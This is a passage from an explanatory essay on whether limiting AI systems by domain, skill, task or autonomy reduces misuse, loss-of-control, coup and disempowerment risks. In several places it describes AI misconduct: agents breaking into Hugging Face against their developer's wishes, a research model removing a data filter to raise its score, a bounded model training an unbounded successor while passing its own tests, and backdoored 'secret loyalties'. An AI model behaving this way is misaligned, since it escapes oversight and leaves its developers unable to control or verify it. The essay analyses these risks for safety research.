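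One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people pick up by doing the work, such as keeping a sample free of contamination or noticing that cells look unhealthy. A chatbot can describe these things, but a description may not be enough. Participants in both groups of the Hong trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it let them watch someone carry out the procedures.

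The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reexamined the participants' conversations and found that the models were frequently wrong. Novices had little chance of noticing these errors. The paper also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

If novices failed because they were clumsy, better chatbots won't help them much, but if they failed because they followed wrong instructions, they were held back by a weakness in the models that is already disappearing. Hong and colleagues' data fit a mixture of the two explanations. Participants got usable instructions for growing cells but struggled to assemble DNA, for which the models often recommended the wrong materials.

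Some biologists think that inexperience was never much of a safeguard. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Brent and McKelvey conclude in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that existing models can guide a motivated person. But their evidence is mainly what the models could explain, and the Hong trial shows that a good explanation can still leave someone far from a finished experiment.

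Newer trials haven't settled the matter. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a test in which novices planned a hypothetical project with the help of either Beam, Reflection's new model, or the existing Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material help. The test provides very little evidence for that conclusion, because nobody did any laboratory work, the sample was small, one outlier strongly affected the results, and the difference between the models wasn't statistically significant. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

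Besides knowledge and skill, a would-be attacker needs equipment and regulated materials. The Hong trial supplied both, in a fully equipped laboratory with an inventory that participants could choose from. Participants also did the tasks separately and didn't have to connect them into one project. In these respects the trial was easier than real life for both groups.

Materials are therefore one of the better places to intervene. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check who is ordering it and what the sequence is for. Righetti and colleagues expect physical checkpoints like this one to work better against AI agents than data filters or chatbot refusals, although screening can miss unfamiliar designs and needs to keep improving. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that a nine-measure plan from RAND also includes disrupting access to materials. The United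 States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* article listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

### Cybersecurity, where planning and acting are close together

In biology, somebody has to do physical work before anyone gets hurt. A cyberattack can be done entirely on computers, so a system that can plan one may also be able to carry it out. It needs only a network connection and permission to run programs, both of which companies give to coding agents.

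AISI measures this ability with a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The simulation is more informative about autonomy than the many security tests that pose one isolated puzzle at a time, because the system has to keep track of what it has learned and build on it for hours.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps of the attack, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second soon afterward. Opus 4.6 had come out in February, so models went from getting halfway to sometimes finishing in about two months.

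As in any long task, errors compound. If the 32 steps were independent and the model had only one try at each, it would need to be about 96% reliable per step to finish three attempts in ten:

0.963³² ≈ 0.30

A model with a 90% chance of success at each step would finish only about 3% of the time. Real models can do better than this because they can try again after a failure. But the calculation shows how a modest improvement in reliability can turn a model that never finishes into one that often does, so a score of zero should give a developer little comfort.

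The simulation lacks the human defenders and active defensive software that protect real companies. It also doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms that would end a real attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but the test couldn't show whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain that the omissions can also make tests underestimate the risk. A model may get stuck at a point where a human partner could easily have helped it, and a criminal using AI could give that help. Outside testers have sometimes surrounded a model with better software and got more out of it than its developer did.

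Evidence from real attacks is harder to interpret. AI companies report that criminals and government-linked groups use their models, but investigators can rarely tell how much the AI contributed because they mostly see the attack itself, not how the attackers prepared it.

Defenders can use the same skill. The second edition of the *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that new models abruptly increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. If the software's owner finds a flaw first and fixes it, everyone who installs the fix is safer. But a hospital may wait months to update a machine that it needs to keep running, and attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime.

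### Whether a system that only hacks could escape control

Transformer's division between misuse and loss of control works less well for cybersecurity than for biology. Skill at designing proteins would not help a tool avoid being switched off, and it is doubtful that such a tool could be said to want that. Hacking, however, is one of the main abilities a system would use to escape the environment where its developer put it.

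The incidents of 2026 showed a mild version of this. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted against their developer's wishes while working on a security exercise. Strictly limiting them to cybersecurity would not have removed any ability they needed for the break-in.

That is still far from a lasting loss of control, which would require an agent to keep going after people tried to stop it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues say this would take several abilities used together, over a long time and in real environments, and in February 2026 they judged that existing systems couldn't do it. For example, models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers to run copies of themselves on. Better hacking could make those checks less of an obstacle, because a system that can take over computers doesn't have to rent them.

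A system that could hack but not plan ahead or deceive anyone would probably get caught. But such a system is unlikely to exist, because a developer who wants a model that is excellent at security work will usually start with a broadly capable one.

Limiting the model's autonomy would help more here. A company could have its model read code and report flaws to an engineer, but give it no network connection and no ability to run an attack. This would greatly reduce the risk that the model itself breaks out, though a dishonest engineer could still exploit the flaws it reports.

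### AI research as a domain that undoes its own bound

A system skilled only in building AI poses a different problem, because it can build AI with skills it lacks. Suppose a company trains a model on computer science and leaves out biology, psychology and politics. The model becomes excellent at designing neural networks, writing training code and running experiments. It couldn't answer a simple question about viruses, but it could train a second model to do so by using texts that cover the missing subjects as well.

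The first model wouldn't have to understand the biology in that library to train another model on it, just as developers routinely train models on text in languages they can't read. The first model's limits wouldn't carry over to the model it builds.

A system could also get around limits on its skill or autonomy by helping to build another system without them. A model whose skill at persuasion is capped at human level could train a successor without the cap. A model that must ask permission before using the internet could write software for an agent that uses it without asking. In each case, the original system would still pass every test of its own limits.

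This doesn't require a hostile AI either. An automated researcher told to get the highest score might remove a data filter simply because the model scores better without it, having never been told what the filter was for.

The skill also carries over to other dangerous fields. Righetti and colleagues point out that building a biological model takes largely the same engineering as building a language model. Three MIT graduate students built Boltz-1, an open model that matches the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, in four months. If agents did the engineering, more people could attempt such projects, including people who want to build a harmful tool.

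A lack of data may slow progress. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 now. The protein database it learned from cost around $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work. An AI researcher can reduce the cost of training, but it can't quickly reproduce that laboratory work. This limits progress in biology and is one reason to control access to new data on dangerous pathogens. It limits language models much less, because their training text is already on the internet.

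### How far automation has gone

AI companies already use AI for much of their research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. There is reason for some caution about the figure, because people still supervise that work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind it. But even a large error in the ratings would leave a substantial increase.

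Anthropic also found no sustained twofold acceleration. The two findings are compatible, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a project consists of 100 days of work, done one day after another, and AI makes 26 of those days take no time at all. The project still takes 74 days:

100 / 74 ≈ 1.35

Even if AI did a quarter of the project instantly and for free, the project would go only 35% faster. To double the speed, AI would have to do half of the project instantly. This calculation isn't an estimate of Anthropic's actual speed, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, and the work it leads still takes time. But it shows that the share of work AI leads can rise a long way before overall progress changes much, and that the last parts to be automated matter most.

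Better AI can do better research, which can produce still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that such feedback loops are not yet self-sustaining.

Suppose that a 10% improvement in AI makes research productive enough to yield a further 4% improvement, which yields another 1.6%, and so on. Each round is 0.4 times as large as the one before, so the total approaches a limit:

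10% + 4% + 1.6% + … = 10% / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7%

The feedback makes the original improvement about two-thirds larger and then dies out. If each round were instead 1.1 times as large as the one before, the improvements would keep growing without further outside input. These numbers are invented, but they show why the important question in such an estimate is whether each round is larger or smaller than the last.

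More complete automation would tend to raise that quantity, while a shortage of chips or easy discoveries would lower it. An estimate for September 2026 is therefore a poor guide to what will happen after a few more generations of models.

Feedback also has more to do with speed than with whether a domain bound holds. A research system could undo its bound by building one successor without the limit, even a slow one, and it wouldn't need to start a runaway process to do so. The lack of self-sustaining feedback gives people time to notice, but it doesn't make the bound hold.

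### Which risks a domain bound removes

The table compares systems whose developers have confined them to one of the three fields.

| Permitted field | What harm requires besides skill | Loss of control | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological design | Laboratory work, equipment and materials | Very unlikely, because the tool can't plan or act | Remains, mainly from people with some expertise |
| Cybersecurity | Network access and weak defenses | Less likely than for a general agent, but hacking helps a system escape | Remains, with few physical obstacles |
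| AI research | Chips, data and permission to train models | Remains, because the system can build what it lacks | Remains, because users can have it build what they want |

Biology fits Transformer's claim best. Limiting a biological design tool to its domain removes nearly all of the loss-of-control risk but almost none of the misuse risk. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself, obtaining the materials or doing the experiments. The risk would increase if people connected design tools to general agents and automated laboratories, but the combined system would then no longer be limited to one domain.

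Cybersecurity is an intermediate case. Limiting a system to this field leaves the risk of misuse in place and gives weaker protection against loss of control. How much weaker depends on the system's access and on how much general ability it gained along with its hacking skill.

In AI research, the bound fails for both. Transformer's claim that loss of control requires AGI may be true here, but it is little reassurance if a system that is not an AGI can build one. Limiting what the system may train might solve this, though limiting what it knows can't. Limits on training are more promising if people control the chips, because training a powerful model takes a great many of them and is hard to do unnoticed inside a well-run company.

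Someone still has to check each training run, and companies have begun to hand some of that work to AI too. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues warn that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee their AI, including in safety tests, and that people may struggle to verify that oversight. If the same model writes the training code, reviews it and reports that the filters are still in place, the company depends on that model alone for evidence that the successor model has the intended limits.

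## Risks from the people who command and rely on bounded systems

Limits on a system do not improve the motives or judgment of the people who give it orders or rely on what it produces. This is true even if the limits work and the system lacks the knowledge its developer removed, stops when it finishes a task and never acts without permission. The limits may even lead people to hand over more work, because a controllable system is easier to trust.

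Bounding a system may create these risks, enlarge them or leave them in place, depending on how an unbounded system would behave. An unbounded system that still obeyed its owner would usually be more dangerous in the wrong hands than a bounded one. If it instead pursued its own goals, its owner couldn't rely on it to carry out a selfish plan, but it would be dangerous for other reasons.

### Temptation for the person in charge

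Yudkowsky proposed task-directed AGI as a safer kind of system, but the Arbital entry on it describes "ongoing moral hazard" as an obvious disadvantage. Economists use "moral hazard" for the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the consequences. Here it means something closer to temptation, because the user of a powerful, obedient system can gain a great deal from a harmful order while other people suffer the harm.

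A sovereign, which pursues long-term goals without taking orders, tempts people mainly while they are building it. They could give it selfish goals, but they may not have any special power over others at that stage. A task-directed AGI can tempt the people who command it for as long as it is in use, because they keep giving it new orders and may become more powerful each time it succeeds.

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that whoever controls a task-directed system uses it to seize more power. If the years are independent, the chance that this happens at least once in 30 years is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. A sovereign whose builders had a single 10% chance of giving it selfish goals would carry less of this risk. But the builders' choice might be permanent, whereas courts or voters might still stop someone who abused a task-directed system in its fifth year.

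A task bound does little to prevent abuse of power, because a long abuse can consist of short jobs. A governor might ask for a list of officials who talk to journalists, then for a summary of their debts, then for a draft of a new secrecy law. The system stops after each job, so it never exceeds its bound. The people who command a bounded system are tempted to abuse it for longer than they would be with a sovereign AI, but they have less to gain than they would from an equally obedient system without limits.

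Ordinary criminals pose the same problem because they could use a loyal AI system in place of accomplices who might refuse. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre suggests that improvements on current methods may be enough to prevent this if companies manage their systems and control access responsibly. He doesn't suggest the same for powerful models that anyone can download and modify.

### How a loyal AI workforce could make a coup easier

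A coup normally needs many people, including soldiers to seize buildings, technicians to keep communications running, and officials to carry out the new leader's orders. Any of them can refuse or warn somebody. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in an established democracy. They describe three ways it could happen:

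- A head of state or a military commander replaces human staff with AI systems that are loyal only to the leader.
- Someone at an AI company builds secret loyalties into its systems. A military robot might pass every security test and then turn on the government that bought it.
- A few people have exclusive access to superhuman skill in strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design, and use it to gain power until they can take over.

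A plot is easier to keep secret when fewer people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. A plot with 500 participants then has a 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, chance of staying secret. If AI systems do most of the work and only 20 people need to know, the chance rises to 82%. Real conspirators don't act independently, since soldiers often wait to see what others do, but a smaller plot still has fewer people who could expose it.

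Copies of one AI model will tend to respond alike to an illegal order, unlike soldiers, some of whom may obey while others refuse. A model that reliably refused to help with a coup could therefore be a stronger safeguard than an army of people with mixed loyalties. But anyone who managed to remove the refusal would remove it from every copy at once.

Applied to the four bounds, the mechanism gives these results:

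| Bound | What it could block | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Help with weapons or hacking, if the model lacks those skills | Surveillance, propaganda and administration, which use ordinary office skills |
| Skill cap | Superhuman strategy, persuasion and weapons design | Replacement of soldiers and officials by systems that are only as good as people |
| Task | A system that keeps expanding its leader's power without new orders | A coup divided into small, finite jobs |
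| Autonomy | Operations without human cooperation, if independent people must approve them | Anything the leader can approve alone |

The autonomy bound is the most promising of the four, but only if someone other than the leader must approve the system's actions. A rule that "a human must authorize every use of force" does not constrain a general who is the one giving authorization. If AI only advised and human soldiers still had to carry out each order, they could refuse, so most of the old safeguard would remain. None of the four bounds reliably reveals a secret loyalty, because a system could stay within all its limits until it received a signal.

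Davidson and colleagues therefore propose safeguards that deal mainly with who controls AI. They say developers should set and enforce rules against using their systems to seize power, audit the systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced capabilities with several parties. Governments should adopt principles for their own use of AI and oversee the leading developers more closely. They should also buy AI for critical functions from several independent suppliers, so that a company that had corrupted its own model would control only part of the government's systems.

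The people who run these safeguards could also abuse them. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *AI-enabled coups* described a cynical scenario in which leaders install their allies to supervise AI companies in the name of preventing a coup. Leaders who took the danger seriously might also race harder against rival countries. The commenter didn't endorse this picture, but it is still a good reason to divide oversight among bodies that compete with one another, such as a legislature and the courts, instead of creating one powerful inspector.

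Sharing access also creates risks. The online post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* predicts that other developers, and eventually open models, will match the hacking skill of Claude Mythos. It argues that a smaller group could then disrupt important digital infrastructure at a politically opportune moment. Disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it, so the post describes a contribution to a coup more than a complete one. Even so, wider access to dangerous skills would reduce the advantage insiders have when few people hold them, but would help everyone else who might want to attack.

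Someone plotting a coup can't build a loyal workforce from AI systems that ignore orders, so research that makes AI obedient also makes it more useful for a coup. Bounds on obedient systems reduce the danger but don't remove it, since a large number of merely competent AI workers may be enough to carry out a coup.

### Institutions that stop needing people

People can also lose power without anyone plotting to take it, which Kulveit and colleagues call "gradual disempowerment". They argue that institutions serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people, and that AI could end that dependence.

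People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence them implicitly, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence may matter more, though it is hard to notice because nobody has seen a modern society without it.

The economy is their clearest example. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and labor has received about 60% of GDP for more than a century. People can buy what they want largely because somebody pays them to work. If AI did most of the work and there were no unprecedented redistribution, most people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to produce what those people need.

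Governments could similarly become less responsive to their citizens if they lived on taxes from AI companies. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and, as Kulveit and colleagues note, tend to be less responsive to them. Suppose that 80% of a government's revenue depends on people's work. If half the workforce goes on strike, the government loses 40% of its revenue and will probably negotiate. If only 10% of its revenue depends on people's work, the same strike costs it 5%, and it might wait for the strike to end.

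Beliefs that badly harmed their followers have tended to disappear along with the communities that held them, because people were the only means of spreading ideas. If AI systems write, select and pass on most of what people read, a belief could keep spreading even while it badly harmed the people who held it.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to correct another can just move the problem. For example, taxing AI companies to pay every citizen an income would solve the shortage of money. But citizens whose taxes once funded the state would then depend on it, so it would have more power over them and less reason to listen to them.

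In a mild case, people live comfortably but have little say in what the economy produces or what the law requires. In a more severe case, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities even though total output is rising. Kulveit and colleagues consider a permanent loss of human influence an existential catastrophe, and think it could plausibly lead to extinction.

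Kulveit and colleagues stress that institutions can drift away from human interests even while each AI system does what its specification requires. Limiting each system to tasks that end doesn't remove this risk, because an economy can run on such tasks. Limiting one system to a domain helps only if other systems don't cover the rest. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, workers moved to others. A hundred narrow AI systems, one for each profession, could leave workers with few jobs to move to, just as a single general system could.

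An autonomy bound could reduce the risk of disempowerment if it kept real decisions with people rather than asking them to approve requests they don't check. In other cases, bounding might speed up disempowerment by making systems easier to trust. A bank would hesitate to hand its lending to a system that might resist correction, but it has much less reason to hesitate over one with a fixed task and a dependable off switch. An equally trusted unbounded system would pose a larger risk because it could replace people in more roles.

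### Objections to gradual disempowerment

In *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, an online exchange with Christiano, Ngo compares narrow AI to past technologies, which have usually made people better off overall, and to machines that surpassed people in physical strength without taking over the world. He expects powerful narrow AI to improve people's ability to steer the future in many ways, and asks why the harms should outweigh that benefit.

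Christiano agrees that people could benefit enormously, but he is concerned about relative influence. Until now, human reasoning has been almost the only thing that steers society toward distant goals, and AI will soon compete with it. Unlike a steam engine, which works equally well for any purpose, AI may be better at pursuing some purposes than others, particularly those that are easy to measure. This is because developers choose AI systems by trial and error and need a result they can score. He expects organizations with measurable goals, such as profit or growth, to gain resources at the expense of those whose goals are harder to measure.

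Ngo doubts that pursuing measurable goals is such an advantage. A company that maximizes this year's revenue may go bankrupt, while a rival that aims at sustainable growth survives. He thinks that doing well on measures matters more than real performance only where the people who decide who succeeds look at nothing but the measures. Christiano replies that long-term survival and wealth are measurable too, so successful companies may still drift away from what people value.

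Ngo and Christiano also disagree about what counts as steering. Ngo suggests that Facebook's news feed steers society toward political polarization in a weak sense, without being an agent, and that such systems aren't a serious long-term danger. Christiano thinks the feed does this only in the sense that a toaster steers the world toward toast, because polarization is a side effect and a better feed wouldn't necessarily produce more of it. He worries about systems that get better at bringing about distant results as the technology improves. The two are close on this point, which suggests that bounding does help. A recommendation system with no long-term goal can do real harm, but it won't get steadily better at taking control of the future.

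People who notice and dislike the direction of change may still fail to correct it. They could keep working on AI safety and replace bad systems with better ones, but Christiano argues that change may come too quickly, or that people may put too little effort into the problem until replacement is no longer possible. Kulveit and colleagues add that the companies gaining power from AI would use some of that power to influence laws and public opinion.

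*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption, made in this and similar scenarios, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. AI depends on chip factories, power plants and paying customers. If falling wages destroyed the market for AI products, or unrest closed data centers, progress could stall before people's loss of influence became permanent. But such an interruption might itself be a disaster.

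None of these arguments settles how likely gradual disempowerment is, and the evidence that could settle it doesn't exist yet. Kulveit and colleagues suggest collecting some of it, for example by tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision and what fraction of major corporate decisions they make. A fall in labor's share of income wouldn't be enough evidence of disempowerment on its own, because the money might go to human shareholders who still control the companies.

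### Technology that outruns judgment

People who keep their influence can still use it badly. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currency, worries that AI will speed up science and technology more than the thinking needed to use them well. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, a page introducing an interview with him, asks whether AI's competence in philosophy and strategy will inevitably lag dangerously behind its skill in coding, mathematics and science.

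AI may lag in ethics and politics partly because answers there are harder to check than answers in programming or mathematics. Developers can run a program or use a computer to verify a formal proof, so they can reward a model for millions of correct answers. Nobody has a similar test for whether a society should create digital minds or how it should divide the resources of space. If people reward the answers that sound best, the model may learn to sound wise without becoming wiser. Developers can also earn more from a model that finds new drugs than from one that improves ethical theory.

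An obedient system makes the lag more serious because it carries out even its user's mistaken wishes. Wei Dai has argued that human intuitions developed in a narrow range of situations and may fail outside it. A user who controls a new technology may not even recognize that using it raises a moral question.

The idea resembles older proposals to choose which kinds of knowledge advance first. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* quotes a definition that prioritizes risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing progress. For AI, that would mean prioritizing work on the scientific and philosophical problems of safety over work on capability.

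Confining AI to science and engineering could speed up technology without speeding up the institutions that govern it. Aguirre wants to give biologists, chemists and medical researchers powerful tools, arguing that human scientists can supply what the tools lack. He accepts that cures will take longer than they would with AGI. If these tools can't also help with law, ethics or diplomacy, the domain limit would itself cause some of the imbalance, since a general system need not have it.

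How bad this would be depends on what one compares. Suppose AI confined to science produces 50 years' worth of ordinary technological progress in a decade, while ethics and governance advance by the usual ten. An unbounded system produces 100 years' worth of technology and 40 years' worth of ethics and governance. These numbers are invented:

| | Technology | Ethics and governance | Ratio | Gap |
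|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI confined to science | 50 years | 10 years | 5 to 1 | 40 years |
| Unbounded AI | 100 years | 40 years | 2.5 to 1 | 60 years |

The confined system makes progress more lopsided but leaves fewer new technologies that laws haven't caught up with. It is safer if the danger comes from the number of those technologies, but may be worse if the danger comes from how much each decision-maker has to handle with the advice available. Slower progress also gives people time to respond, which is a strong argument for limits.

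The imbalance may not be inevitable. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* says superintelligent systems may be philosophically competent by default, because the abilities that make them intelligent also help with philosophy. It also proposes an "escalating ladder", which begins with philosophers judging AI systems' work to produce systems that are better at philosophy than people are today. Their judgments would give developers something to train on, but philosophers disagree about what good work is, and a model could inherit the tastes of the philosophers who judged it.

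People also disagree about what philosophy is. Language models already do some of it well if its main purpose is to clarify language and expose confused arguments, but their skill with words is less reassuring if philosophy has to build and test general theories about what matters.

Besides tools for science, Aguirre wants AI to help people trace where information came from, coordinate on shared problems and deal with large organizations through assistants legally bound to put their users first. This would reduce the imbalance, but it requires systems that understand politics and people, and a strict domain bound would exclude such systems.

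### Fluent answers outside the tested field

People can also misjudge AI in much more ordinary ways. A system may do well in the field where its developer tested it and badly just outside it, yet write with the same confidence in both cases. Its user often can't tell where the field ends.

In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a claim for about £89 million, the claimant's side cited 45 legal authorities, 18 of which didn't exist, according to a June 2025 judgment of the High Court in London. The claimant had done research with publicly available AI tools, among other sources, and his solicitor relied on it without checking that the cases were real. Chatbots can discuss legal principles fluently, and some do well on law exams, but neither ability means they can find genuine precedents.

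The case shows that even a trained professional may fail to check fluent work in his own field. It doesn't show how often this happens, since courts learn only about mistakes that somebody catches. In the biology trial described earlier, novices often received wrong advice from general models and had little chance of noticing.

Good results inside the tested field can hide the problem. Suppose a hospital tests an AI assistant on questions about drug doses for adults and finds that it is right 99% of the time. Staff start asking it about children too. Those questions make up 5% of the total, and it gets only 70% of them right. Out of 1,000 questions:

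- 950 concern adults, with 1% wrong, or 9.5 errors.
- 50 concern children, with 30% wrong, or 15 errors.

The assistant still answers nearly 98% of questions correctly, so the staff have good reason to trust it. But about 60% of its errors come from the 5% of questions that nobody tested.

A domain bound can lead users to rely on wrong answers, because a model trained on filtered data may still answer questions about the subject it never learned. Aguirre acknowledges that narrow systems may also have weaknesses in unusual cases, which attackers could exploit. An unbounded model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but its users might check its answers less and so be less likely to catch the remaining errors.

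Refusal could prevent much of the harm. If the hospital's assistant declined four out of five questions about children, it would answer only ten and make about three errors instead of 15. But the filtering experiments suggested that a model can learn to refuse a whole missing subject more easily than one missing specialty within it. The assistant might answer a question about a tall 15-year-old because it looks like a question about an adult.

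Some tasks are unsuitable for automation, even by an accurate system. Aguirre calls automating them "inappropriate" and gives judicial matters and life-and-death decisions as examples. Even if a court tested an AI system on the facts of past cases and found it more consistent than judges, the test wouldn't show that a defendant should lose the chance to be heard by a person.

Relying on a system can also make its output harder to check later. Grey and Segerie use "enfeeblement" to describe people coming to depend on AI for mental work they used to do themselves. Kulveit and colleagues expect some loss of skill to come even earlier, because students and employers have less reason to invest in a skill they expect AI to take over. A hospital that sends every question about children's doses to a pharmacist has a good safeguard for now, but in ten years it may have trouble hiring a pharmacist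 who has worked out such a dose without the assistant.

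## Whether bounded systems can be useful enough to stay bounded

Limits on an AI system last only as long as someone chooses to maintain them. A hospital has little reason to replace a limited system that meets its needs, but a company has a strong reason to replace its own if it keeps losing customers to rivals whose systems have fewer limits. Bounding can therefore work as a long-term policy only if limited systems do enough of what people want, and people disagree about how much is enough and what the systems are for.

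### A safe and useful range

In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post written at the research organization Convergence Analysis, Mateusz Bagiński imagines a space with one dimension for each AI capability. Systems past one threshold can deliver a significant part of the benefits of superintelligence, and systems past a second have a combination of capabilities so dangerous that people could not limit their effects or interrupt them. He conjectures that people can safely get the key benefits of superintelligence from systems in the region between the two thresholds, which he calls the "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities".

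Systems in the zone would be very good at some things and poor at others. One of his examples is a laboratory assistant that searches the literature for possible drugs and tests them on miniature organs grown from cells. It would need to understand chemistry and correct its own failed experiments, but be bad at persuasion and at the kind of computer engineering that would let it copy itself elsewhere. A person or a non-AI program would check each experiment before it began.

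Several things would have to be true for the conjecture to hold:

- For some valuable kinds of work, the abilities that make a system useful don't also make it dangerous.
- Developers can build systems with such uneven abilities, and can tell when they have succeeded.
- A system's effects stay within its field, and any damage inside the field is tolerable.
- If developers misjudge a system, people notice the harm and stop it before it becomes unacceptable.
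- The system stays in the zone as it learns, as people modify it and as its surroundings change.
- Enough developers are willing to build systems like this.

Bagiński lists whether the zone exists at all among his open questions, so the conjecture is a proposal for research and not a finding.

Bagiński also excludes fields that combine large dangers with poor understanding, because developers can't keep damage within tolerable limits unless they know what could go wrong. His example is automating AI alignment research, though he would allow bounded systems to do parts of it that people can reliably check. This exclusion is a significant loss because it largely rules out the work Carlsmith had hoped limited systems might do, which was to help researchers find a safety strategy for stronger ones.

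He uses "high-risk" more broadly, for any field where the useful abilities are hard to separate from the harmful ones, such as self-driving cars, medical research and psychotherapy. He doesn't exclude these fields, but they need much more care.

His evidence that a system can have some abilities without others is mostly from early 2025. For instance, OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but couldn't play tic-tac-toe well. These gaps were accidental, like the ones that closed between GPT-4 and GPT-5. He also mentions dyslexia, which impairs reading but leaves general intelligence intact. But he recognizes that the comparison with people also weakens his case, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

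The zone may exist in some fields but not others. Bagiński's software engineering agent would write and test programs but be unable to plant a backdoor, a hidden way into a program. A programmer who knows how to keep backdoors out already knows most of how to plant one. The laboratory assistant seems easier to build, since chemistry doesn't require much skill at persuasion.

### The weak-system dilemma

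Yudkowsky thinks that a safe and useful range doesn't exist for the purpose that matters most. He makes the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, publishes in an edited version:

1. Soon after one developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, others will be able to as well. He suggests five more within two years.
2. Somebody must therefore use AI to prevent the others from doing so, which the edited version calls a "pivotal use".
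3. A system weak enough to be safe because of its weakness can't do anything that powerful.
4. A system that can do it is dangerous unless its developers have solved alignment.

To convey how much power this would take, Yudkowsky uses the example of destroying every GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI. He doesn't recommend it. He also compares a very weak AI to a sponge, which is perfectly safe but won't stop another company from building something lethal.

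One developer's restraint achieves little. Suppose, for illustration, that six developers each have an independent 10% chance of building a catastrophic system this decade. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If the most careful developer builds only bounded systems, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

The dilemma assumes that the purpose of bounded systems is to stop other people's AI. By that standard, a laboratory assistant that cures several cancers has failed. But if its purpose is to cure cancer, it has succeeded, and the danger from other developers needs a separate solution.

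Coordination could be that solution. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes that people collectively close the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence while continuing to build limited tools. If treaties and legal limits reduced each of the six developers' chances to 1%, the total would fall to about 6% without any AI having to stop anybody, so the bounded systems would only have to be useful.

Yudkowsky anticipates this reply in *AGI Ruin*. He argues that restraint by all the powerful developers would only buy time, because chips and algorithms would keep improving until weaker groups could build the same thing. He makes an exception for a complete worldwide halt to progress in both. So he and Aguirre disagree mainly about how thoroughly people can coordinate and how much a delay is worth. Aguirre thinks a delay is worth a lot because, if AGI turns out to have enormous benefits, people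 can still build it once they know how to do so safely, whereas a catastrophe caused by rushing might be permanent.

Bagiński is in a more awkward position, because he proposed bounded AI for a world in which slowing down looks unlikely. A commenter on his post objected that convincing the leading companies wouldn't be enough, since many others would eventually be able to build dangerous systems. Bagiński replied that how people see the risks and benefits depends partly on what kind of AI is available. A drug company that already has a good AI laboratory assistant would give up less by supporting a ban on AGI. That is a reasonable hope, but coordination would still be necessary, and bounded AI would only make it easier.

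### Why agents might outcompete tools

Even if nobody builds a catastrophic system, competition may weaken the limits on AI systems' autonomy. Gwern Branwen makes two arguments for this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

His economic argument is that agents are worth more because they act. People who ask for directions want to reach their destination, and most would happily skip the driving. A person who must approve every action also slows the process, and this matters more as the AI gets faster. If an AI takes nine minutes to prepare an order and a manager takes one minute to approve it, removing the manager saves 10% of the time. If a better AI prepares the order in 0.9 minutes, the process takes 1.9 minutes, and removing the manager saves 53%.

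A person who works with an AI system may eventually make the results worse. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. From around 2007, human errors, such as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

He also argues that agents become more intelligent because they can choose their own data, computation and experiments. Suppose a fault entered a program in one of 1,024 successive versions. A system that must list all its tests in advance has to test nearly every version to be sure of finding the first faulty one. A system that chooses each test after seeing the last result can start in the middle and halve the possibilities each time, so it needs only ten tests. Doctors use the same principle when they end a clinical trial early because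 the results are already clear. An agent can also spend more computation on hard questions and less on easy ones.

Branwen gives a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose only to answer, so it can match any tool, and it does better whenever acting helps. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. He concludes that relying on tools is a "highly unstable equilibrium", because anyone who switches to agents gains in two ways.

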